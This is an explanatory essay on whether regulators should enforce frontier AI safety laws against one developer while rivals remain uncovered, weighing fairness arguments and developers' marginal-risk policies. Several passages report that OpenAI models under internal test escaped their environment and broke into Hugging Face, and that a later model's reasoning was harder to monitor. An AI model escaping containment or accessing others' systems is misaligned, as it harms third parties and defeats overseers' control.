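# Fairness of enforcing frontier AI rules against one developer before others are regulated

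## How safety rules come to bind one AI developer before its rivals

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. Governments have only recently begun to write safety rules specifically for such companies. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws that start in 2027, and a bill for a national regime is before the US Congress. These rules do not cover every developer at the same time, and they may never cover some. This has led to a dispute over whether it is fair for a government to hold one developer to a safety rule while a competitor with a comparable product is not bound by it, and whether the developer's complaint,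 if valid, is a reason to delay or weaken enforcement.

Under California's law, the duty to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks begins at $500 million in revenue. Suppose that firm A took in $600 million last year and firm B took in $400 million. The firms compete for the same customers and trained their newest models with the same very large amount of computing power, and the models do equally well on tests of dangerous capability. Neither firm has published a plan. The state's attorney general can sue firm A for up to $1 million but has no claim against firm B.

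The rule in this example is under-inclusive because its text leaves out an actor who poses the same danger. If the law covered firm B starting next January, on a timetable both firms could read in advance, it would be a phased rollout. If firm B had also earned $600 million and broken the same duty in the same month, but the attorney general sued only firm A, that would be selective enforcement, which means applying a rule to only some of those who break it.

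People often confuse selective enforcement, under-inclusive rules and phased rollouts, because firm A ends up in court alone in each case. But firm B has broken a rule only under selective enforcement, so only then can firm A accuse an official of favouritism. If the rule is under-inclusive, firm A's complaint is against the legislature that chose whom to cover. If an attorney general dropped the case out of sympathy, the law still wouldn't cover firm B, and two dangerous models would be unsupervised instead of one. Under a phased rollout, the unequal treatment ends on a known date, and the dispute is about how much firm B can gain before then.

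Some government acts have features of more than one of these categories. An order addressed to a single named company, such as the 2026 export directive to Anthropic, resembles an under-inclusive rule because its terms leave out every rival, and selective enforcement because an official chose the company.

### Size and computing power

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the California law in the example. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the state attorney general enforces it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). It has been in force since 1 January 2026.

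Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. It becomes a "large frontier developer" when it and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Many of the duties depend on the developer's tier. California's *SB 53* requires only large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous warnings. All frontier developers must leave employees free to report dangers to the authorities, but only large developers face the Act's civil penalties, according to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. An analysis by the California Legislature says these penalties can reach $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, making a statement that the Act prohibits, or departing from the developer's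 own safety framework.

Both thresholds are imperfect proxies for danger. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, but a poor guide to what its model can do. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing stays below the revenue threshold. Computing power is a better guide to capability, but training methods improve, and a later model may match an earlier one with fewer operations. The Act does not cover a developer whose models all stay under 10²⁶ operations.

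Part of this gap closes without a change in the law. A company that grows past $500 million becomes a large developer the following January, so the delay for a fast-growing rival is at most about a year. The rest has no end date. California must revisit the Act every year, and the legislature could lower either threshold, but it doesn't have to.

The Act can also miss dangerous conduct by a company it covers. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (August 2026). OpenAI then asked California to extend the Act to models still in training or evaluation, but the legislative session was in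 its final days and it was unclear whether the change could pass in time. This gap applies to all developers, so it gives no rival an advantage, but it shows that calling a company simply "regulated" or "unregulated" can mislead.

Selective enforcement is also possible under SB 53, because one office decides whom to sue. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, November 2025) described Attorney General Rob Bonta's plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". An office that is still recruiting its specialists probably cannot investigate every suspected breach at once, and will have to choose among them. The 2026 complaints against OpenAI raised this issue while the law was still new.

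### Start dates

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois phases in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), whistleblower protections, incident reporting and similar disclosures to the state begin on 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028.

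The audit requirement distinguishes Illinois from the other two states. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year. Neither California nor New York law imposes this duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

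A single start date for everyone does not, on its face, favour one developer over another, but it does treat earlier and later conduct differently. A developer that hides a serious incident from New York in December 2026 breaks no duty under the RAISE Act, while a competitor that does the same a month later may. Illinois adds a further delay for newcomers. Its audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would come under the duty around the start of April 2029, about fifteen months after its established rivals. This is a phased rollout, since the delay is public in advance and applies to any company in the same position.

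Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized" and expects them to work as a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models across the country. If that is right, when the laws take effect matters more than which states passed them. The same reasoning does not apply to a developer that operates from abroad and does little business in those states.

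The EU AI Act sets different deadlines for rival developers depending on when they released their models. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. They cover documentation and copyright and, for the most capable models, risk assessment and incident reporting. Under Article 111(3), a provider that placed a model on the European market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission, which enforces the duties through its AI Office, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

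The exception can give directly competing models different deadlines. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the cut-off. If the July launch counts as placing Grok 4 on the European market, the Commission has been able to fine OpenAI over GPT-5 since August 2026, while xAI has until August 2027 to make Grok 4 comply. The later deadline applies to individual models rather than companies, so OpenAI also has it for its own older models, and xAI does not have it for new ones. As developers retire their older models, the exception covers less of what they sell.

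### Signatures and promises

Developers also bind themselves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. According to the Commission's list of August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code, while xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

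Meta's refusal to sign the code did not exempt it from the AI Act. It has the same legal duties as Google and must show by other means that it meets them, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. The Commission can check a signatory against a list of specific commitments, whereas a company outside the code can argue about what the Act's general language requires. That may be an advantage or a nuisance for the company, depending on how hard the Commission presses. The holdouts have no deadline for signing.

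OpenAI has a further obligation that its rivals do not share. It began as a charity, so when it reorganised its business in October 2025, it needed California's attorney general, who oversees charitable assets, not to oppose the plan. The attorney general's office agreed after OpenAI made concessions in a memorandum of understanding. According to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and remain in California.

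Anthropic, Google and xAI had no charity to convert, so they had no such agreement to negotiate. If OpenAI neglected safety in a way that broke the memorandum but not SB 53, the attorney general could enforce the memorandum against OpenAI but would have no equivalent to enforce against other developers. This is hard to call under-inclusive in the way a revenue threshold is, since OpenAI accepted the terms in return for something it wanted. But a competitor could now lawfully do what OpenAI has promised not to do, and the memorandum sets no date for that to change.

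### The proposed federal tiers

A national law could remove some of these differences, and the leading bill would also create new ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which carries the duties of those below it:

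- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the department.
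- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the department, for continuing assessment.

The top two tiers involve different kinds of scrutiny. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the verification organisation checks whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, and reports at least every six months. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", in a statement published with *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

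The federal threshold for a large developer would cover some companies that California's does not, because its revenue requirement is far lower. It would still exclude a laboratory with enormous spending and no sales, since a developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests. When measuring spending, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts only amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". A Chinese developer that sells to Americans but does its research at home could argue that most of its costs do not count and that it belongs in the lowest tier.

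The tiers would also start at different times. Framework, audit and registration duties would begin one year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The verification duty would begin a year after the department first licenses an organisation with capacity to take on the work, so if this new profession develops slowly, the largest companies would face their strictest duty later.

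Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years and set them to cover the developers who present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in efficiency. But the department could only raise the thresholds. If better methods allowed a developer to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, officials could document the problem, but only Congress could extend the rule. This looks like a real defect in a bill whose thresholds are supposed to follow the risk, and it would tend to widen the gap between covered and uncovered developers over time.

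Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a single developer's work on a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. Any frontier developer could receive such an order, whatever its revenue. The Secretary would have to give reasons for the order, but would not have to explain why a rival's comparable model remained on sale.

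Section 9 of the bill as introduced would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. Lawmakers can end inequality between companies by extending the burden to all of them (levelling up) or lifting it from all of them (levelling down), and Section 9 could do some of both. It has no delayed start date, but the federal framework and audit duties would not begin for at least a year. Large developers might therefore spend that time with no enforceable framework duty under state or federal law.

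That version may not survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report from that month that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. An outline she released on 19 November would replace section 9 with a federal floor that leaves more protective state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November. The bill's page on the legislative tracker LegiScan, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no action by September beyond introduction and referral to two committees. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so any new version will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

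The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. It has relied mainly on a legislative framework, a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement and a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

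In December 2026, then, the position is as follows.

| Route | Who is bound | Who is not | Does the gap close, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold: SB 53, in force | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Smaller frontier developers, for the framework duty and penalties; developers below 10²⁶ operations, for everything | For a growing company, the January after it passes the line; otherwise only by amendment |
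| Start date: RAISE Act and SB 315, enacted | Developers covered from 1 January 2027; large developers for Illinois audits from 1 January 2028 | Anyone, for earlier conduct; newly large developers in Illinois, for 90 days | Yes, on the published dates |
| Older models: EU AI Act, in force | Providers of models marketed since 2 August 2025 | Providers of earlier models, for those models | Yes, on 2 August 2027 |
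| Voluntary signature: EU code, in use | Full signatories; xAI for one chapter | Meta and other non-signatories, though the AI Act still covers them | No date |
| Promise by one company: memorandum of October 2025 | OpenAI | Every rival | No date |
| Federal tiers: FRONTIER Act, not law | Three tiers, by computing power, revenue and spending | Developers below each line | Only if they grow or Congress lowers the lines; officials could only raise them |

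## The case for waiting until rivals are bound

A developer bound by a safety rule before its competitors can think the rule sensible and still ask the government to delay enforcing it. Firm A, from the California example, might promise to publish its safety plan on the day firm B has to publish one too. Its lawyers could appeal to equal treatment, fair play, lost business or the disadvantage of being honest. These arguments rest on different premises and support delay much more strongly for some rules than for others.

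### Equal treatment

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in his article "Noncomparative Justice" (1974), distinguished two ways of working out what a person is due. Sometimes it depends only on the person's own conduct and rights. A court that jails an innocent man wrongs him, however it treats everyone else. In other cases, we have to know what others received. If a teacher excuses one late essay and fails another, the second student has a complaint even though the essay was late. Feinberg called this comparative justice and held that it applies, among other things, to sharing burdens and enforcing general rules.

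Firm A can make the same complaint about firm B. Even if A deserves the whole fine, the state has committed a separate wrong by treating it worse than an equal. The attorney general has no power over B, so the only way to avoid that wrong today is to leave A alone too.

This argument works only if A and B are alike in the ways that matter to the rule. If California chose its revenue threshold to spare companies that cannot afford compliance staff, A's extra $200 million is a relevant difference. The EU's exception for older models is harder to defend, because a model released just before the cut-off is no safer than one released just after.

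The inference from unequal treatment to delay is weaker. Extending the duty to B would restore equality just as well as dropping the case against A, so A needs a further reason to prefer dropping the case. Feinberg's distinction also gives a reason against dropping it. People whom A's model might harm have a claim to protection that doesn't depend on a comparison with anyone, and the usual reply to A, that guilt is personal, is also noncomparative.

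### Fair play

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955) that when people limit their own freedom under common rules, they gain a right to have those who benefit accept the same limits. The American political philosopher John Rawls developed this into a "duty of fair play" in a 1964 essay. He had in mind schemes that work only if nearly everyone cooperates, that require some sacrifice from each participant, and that a cheat could benefit from without contributing.

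Suppose ten boats fish a bay where the stock is shrinking. If all ten stay in harbour one day a week, the stock recovers. If only one stays in, its crew loses a day's pay and the other boats take the fish. It seems unreasonable to demand that sacrifice from a single crew.

Hart's principle gives the captain who stays in only a claim against the nine who go out. The case for waiting depends on the converse, that he owes no restraint until they hold back too. That is plausible for fishing days, because one boat's restraint achieves almost nothing, but not if the captain has been pouring waste oil into the bay. The oil does damage whatever the other boats do, and his duty to stop never depended on an agreement with them.

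AI safety rules include both kinds of duty. A pause in development resembles the day in harbour, at least if rivals use the time to catch up. Keeping a model under test out of other companies' computers resembles the duty not to pour oil. The July 2026 intrusion would have been just as bad for Hugging Face if every other laboratory had been equally careless. The fair-play argument therefore supports waiting when a rule limits the pace of development, but offers very little support when a rule requires a developer to contain its models or report its accidents.

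### Competitive harm

Safety work takes money and time, and a firm that does it alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20 per cent more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

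No regulator ordered these steps, but they indicate how far a demanding rule might set a developer back. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 Mozilla estimate that the best closed American models were just over four months ahead of competing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A six-week delay in training would use up about a third of that lead if it delayed release by the same amount.

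Current rules require much less. California's maximum fine for failing to publish a safety plan is less than 0.2 per cent of firm A's revenue, and the firm can write the plan without stopping training. The complaint would be stronger against an order under section 8 of the proposed FRONTIER Act, which could stop one company's work on a model for 45 days while its rivals continued.

Care also brings some commercial benefits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that competitors became more interested in the practice once candidates told them so. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates cite such practices to fit in at Anthropic. Amodei also concedes that the company has given up revenue and parts of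 its lead, so even on his account the benefits do not always make up for the losses.

A careful firm's lost revenue matters to the public mainly if its customers or influence pass to a more dangerous firm. Determining whether that happens requires evidence beyond firm A's accounts.

### Candour

Much of what outsiders know about the dangers of frontier models comes from the developers that test them and publish the results. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. The Straits Times reported that METR published its finding the next month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A competitor that had not given METR access could be improving its models just as fast without outsiders knowing.

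OpenAI has taken similar risks. It disclosed that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Tom's Hardware. The Next Web reported that the company had also admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July. A prosecutor would find that admission useful. If enforcement tends to fall on the firms that supply the most evidence against themselves, lawyers at every firm have a reason to recommend fewer tests and vaguer reports.

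This is a serious problem, but waiting for rivals would not solve it. Even if the law also covered firm B, the firm that tested more thoroughly would still give the regulator more to act on. Lower penalties for self-reported violations would address the problem directly, and so would requiring every developer to run the same tests. Both remedies are compatible with enforcing the law against A now.

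### Marginal-risk clauses

Leading developers have written versions of these arguments into their safety policies. A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival has already released a comparably dangerous model, on the reasoning that one more such model adds little to the total risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed clause. The framework covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open new routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

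The clause applies only if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. In its announcement of the policy, OpenAI mentioned only a rival that "releases" such a system. The clause also covers a model that the rival keeps in-house, although OpenAI would struggle to confirm much about one.

If the test is met, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires, but only in the capability area concerned. A rival's poor protection against biological misuse would not justify weaker cyber safeguards. OpenAI must also meet three conditions:

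- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

The last condition requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, so the minimum it sets falls with the rival's standards. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still meet the condition. The condition on overall risk should prevent that, but OpenAI makes the assessment itself, and relaxing its safeguards adds least to overall risk when that risk is already highest. Critics objected to the clause, among other parts of the framework, when it was published (Fortune, 2025).

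The clause does prevent one kind of race to the bottom. Suppose two developers both adopt it and the stricter one relaxes to just above the other's level. The laxer one cannot use the clause to go lower, because it would have to stay above the first one's level. But if a developer without such a commitment has lower standards, the others can still relax to just above its level.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company's internal safety group also considers the "baseline risk" from other developers' models when it decides whether the safeguards for a launch are sufficient. The clause's duties to announce a relaxation and keep safeguards stronger than the rival's do not apply to this decision.

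These terms may change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) gives the company more discretion. When deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, Google DeepMind may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and poorly protected. It may also accept security that matches what others apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI must do better than the rival when it relaxes its own requirements. This part of the framework does not require the company to confirm a rival's failings rigorously or announce that it has relied on them.

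Google DeepMind also observes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. A company that accepts this reasoning still has grounds to adopt the other safeguards alone, because their value depends less on what rivals do.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company, whatever its rivals did, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause and turned some demanding safeguards, including a high standard of security against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI describes its initial reaction as "rather negative", but notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

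Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective 8 July, explains the change. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others press on with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This public version of the competitive argument concerns total risk rather than one company's revenue. Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a forecast. OpenAI's clause would not allow a relaxation based on a forecast.

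Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in some cases. These are roughly models that could replace all its research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such a case, it will delay until it at least matches them. It doesn't promise to delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards, but says it would "strongly consider" a pause in that case.

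Not knowing what a rival is doing therefore has opposite effects on the two companies' commitments. If OpenAI cannot establish what a competitor has done, the clause does not allow it to relax, whereas these promises to delay apply to Anthropic only if it can establish that its competitors are careful or far behind. Since developers know little about each other's unreleased models, this difference could matter more than anything else in the wording.

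No company claims in these provisions that it may break a law because a rival is free to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic both cover their legal duties in separate documents, and the marginal-risk reasoning concerns how far they will go voluntarily. That reasoning is evidence that developers take unequal restraint seriously, but it doesn't commit them to asking regulators to wait.

### Binding everyone or binding no one yet

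A company that objects to uneven rules may want the legislature to cover its rivals, or it may want the regulator to delay enforcement against it until that happens. In public, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly asked for their rivals to be covered, which is compatible with full enforcement in the meantime.

OpenAI called for "common-sense AI regulation" in April 2026, according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!*. In August it asked California to widen SB 53, which would have added to OpenAI's own duties. In September it argued for international standards, partly to avoid fragmented national rules and to solve the collective-action problem that Anthropic describes. It named both state laws and a federal framework as useful means of regulation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

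Amodei proposed in November that legislation should require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. He also wanted it to limit how fast AI can improve itself and to govern the pace of frontier development. Anthropic began to follow parts of this plan alone, but less strictly. The Straits Times reported that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. He said that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. The difference is still consistent with the fair-play argument, in which a company gives up something alone and offers to give up more if others do.

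Companies that call for uniform rules often also complain about a "patchwork" of state laws. A developer that sells across the country may have to follow several sets of definitions, deadlines and reporting forms, and the legal work adds little to safety. This is a reasonable argument for a single national rule, but it gives little support for waiting until rivals are bound, because every large developer that does business in Illinois has to follow the same Illinois law. The three state laws are also similar, so the patchwork is modest so far.

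A proposal to regulate every developer can still leave them all unregulated for a while, as the FRONTIER Act could in its original form. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect. thezvi reports that Amodei treats his five principles as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws across the board.

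Waiting also requires deciding which rivals count. If firm A means its American competitors, Congress could bind them all with one statute. If it means every developer with a comparable model, including Chinese companies that publish their models for anyone to download, the wait could last many years or never end. The request is much easier to defend if firm A names the competitors and includes an expiry date, which would make it a request for a phased rollout.

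Critics suspect that large companies ask for uniform rules because they can afford them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, acknowledged in 2018 that a company of its size has the resources to comply with new rules but a smaller one might find it harder, according to Reason. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let AI companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, found it suspicious that American developers called for a slower pace just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them.

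OpenAI denies that it wants to entrench incumbents. Von Thun and Loke accept that the companies' safety concerns are genuine, and a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. Von Thun proposes that public authorities decide what safety requires, citing the EU AI Act as an example. Lawmakers can also spare small firms, as California does with its revenue threshold and as Anthropic recommends.

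But an exemption for small firms recreates the inequality that firm A complains about, because A can say that the law exempts B, an equally dangerous rival. If the law covers B, the cost falls hardest on the smaller company, and critics can say that A has used safety to burden a challenger. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by exempting firms with less dangerous models, whatever their revenue. B would then have to publish a plan, because its model is as dangerous as A's, but a small company with a weak model would not.

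## The case for enforcing now against whoever is bound

The opposite view is that a government should enforce a safety rule against every developer the rule covers from the day it takes effect, and treat uncovered rivals as a separate problem. Its supporters can agree that firm A is worse off than firm B, and even that this is unfair to A, but they deny that the unfairness is a reason to leave A's model unsafe.

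### Duties of restraint and duties not to endanger

The case for enforcing now starts from the premise that a duty not to endanger others still holds when a competitor is careless. The fishing captain's duty to keep waste oil out of the bay was of this kind, while staying in harbour one day a week was a duty of restraint.

The captain's duties differ in who could waive them. The ten crews made the harbour agreement for their own benefit, so together they could cancel it. They could not agree among themselves to allow oil dumping, because it would harm swimmers and mussel farmers, who had no say. This distinction is harder to apply to AI, since people who want developers to slow down usually want it for the public's sake too. A more useful test for AI rules is whether one firm's compliance protects anyone while its rivals do nothing.

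Suppose two laboratories each run an independent 2 per cent risk per year that a model under test escapes and does serious damage. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory improves its containment and cuts its own risk to 0.5 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 2.5 per cent. The public would be safer still if both improved, but one laboratory's cut of 1.5 percentage points lowers the combined risk by almost as much.

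Deliberate misuse is different because a criminal needs only one model. If firm B offers an equally capable model without safeguards, an attacker can use that one, and A's safeguards may prevent very little. They would still stop people who don't know about B's model or can't access it. But the premise is weakest for misuse, which is also where the marginal-risk clauses in developers' policies make the most sense.

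### Tugs without radios

A federal appeals court in New York faced a version of firm A's excuse in *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932. In March 1928 two tugs were each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast. They passed a harbour of refuge in Delaware around midnight in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey. A government weather station had broadcast a warning of strengthening winds the evening before the gale, but the tug masters didn't hear it because their personal radio sets were broken and the tugs' owner had not supplied any.

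Only one company on the coast equipped its tugs with radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held an owner that had not done so liable, in an opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*. He reasoned that a whole trade can be slow to take up a useful device, so common practice does not determine how much care the law requires. For some precautions, "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The reasons for carrying a radio did not depend on what other tugs carried. A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave warnings that a crew could get in no other way. A tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges also had little power to manoeuvre in a storm.

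The case is a limited precedent for firm A. Hand found that the trade had no settled custom, since some tugs had radios and others did not, so he didn't need his remark about universal disregard to decide the case. The precaution was also cheap. Publishing a safety plan is comparable, but closer monitoring that takes 20 per cent more computing power is less so. Finally, every tug owner had the same duty of care, including those whose barges never sank, whereas firm A complains that the law gives it a duty that B does not have. Hand's reasoning explains why B's conduct is no excuse for A, but it doesn't justify exempting B.

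In a later New York case, *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was leaving his bath in 1976 when the glass door shattered and cut him badly. State law required safety glass in bathrooms, but only for doors installed since July 1973, and his was older. New York's highest court held that a jury could still find the landlord negligent, because safety glass was cheap and landlords had used it for replacements for years. The court nevertheless ordered a new trial because it found that the jury should not have heard about a statute that did not protect this tenant.

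By the same reasoning, firm B's exemption from SB 53 would not excuse it from taking reasonable care, and people it injured might be able to sue. So B is less free than A suggests. But the injured people might not be able to use SB 53 as the standard for judging B's conduct, and they could sue only after they were harmed.

### The dispute over arbitrary punishment

Philosophers have argued most closely about unequal enforcement in debates over the American death penalty. In *The Ultimate Punishment* (1986), the legal scholar Ernest van den Haag put US homicides at about 20,000 a year. Courts sentenced fewer than 300 murderers to death each year, and states executed no more than 30. Opponents of the penalty argued that luck and race had too much influence on who was executed.

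Van den Haag replied that guilt is personal. If a murderer deserves to die, he is just as guilty and deserves it just as much when another murderer escapes. Van den Haag accepted that racial discrimination would violate the Constitution, but argued that even if a lottery decided which of the guilty were punished, those punished would not be wronged. He thought the injustice lay in letting the others off, and the remedy was to punish more of them. Perfect equality would require the same court to try every offender at the same time, so he considered unequal justice the best any state could do.

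He had made the same argument in 1978, and the philosopher Stephen Nathanson answered that earlier version in *Does It Matter if the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?* (1985). In one of Nathanson's examples, which Stichter discusses in *The Structure of Death Penalty Arguments* (2014), a teacher catches three students plagiarising and punishes only one. Nathanson thought the teacher wronged that student, and that if she could not punish all three, it would be better to punish none. He also imagined a state that executes people who commit murder on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday and imprisons the rest. He thought these executions unjust even if every murderer deserved to die, because the day of the week has nothing to do with how bad a murder is.

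Avraham and Statman (2013), in *More on the Comparative Nature of Desert*, take a position between the two. They argue that a deserved punishment becomes unjust when contempt for the offender motivates it, as when a judge is harsher to members of a race he despises. If a prison has one place left and the judge tosses a coin between two equally guilty people, the loser is unlucky but cannot complain of injustice. They would say the same about the murderers in Nathanson's weekday example if the state could not afford to execute everyone. But a mayor who closes only one of several shops that broke environmental rules acts wrongly if she chose it because its owner is Black or to settle a personal feud.

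This seems the most convincing of the three positions. It also explains why the plagiarism case is troubling, since we suspect the teacher has something against the student. On this view, firm A has little reason to complain about a revenue threshold or a start date, which need not reflect hostility to anyone. But it would have a serious complaint if an official sued it because its chief executive had criticised the governor.

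Van den Haag also argued that criminals accept the risk of punishment when they break the law. Bedau (1987), in *Justice in Punishment and Assumption of Risks*, objected that this argument would protect officials who choose whom to punish on irrelevant grounds. Firm A could have avoided its fine by publishing a plan, which answers a complaint about the fine but not a complaint that officials chose Firm A out of spite.

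### Preventing harm instead of punishing

Nathanson thought arbitrariness counted especially against execution, because death is the most severe penalty and seemed unnecessary for public safety. He did not think it ruled out every punishment, since some others do seem necessary. By his reasoning, a state could keep imprisoning violent offenders even if some escaped punishment. An order to contain a dangerous model is even easier to defend, because its whole purpose is to protect the public.

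Such an order depends on danger, not guilt. An inspector who tells a factory to repair a leaking tank has to show that it leaks, regardless of who is to blame, and a second leaking tank across the road doesn't make the first one safe. Van den Haag's point therefore still applies if danger replaces guilt. It applies fully to accidents, where each unsafe model adds its own risk, but only partly to misuse.

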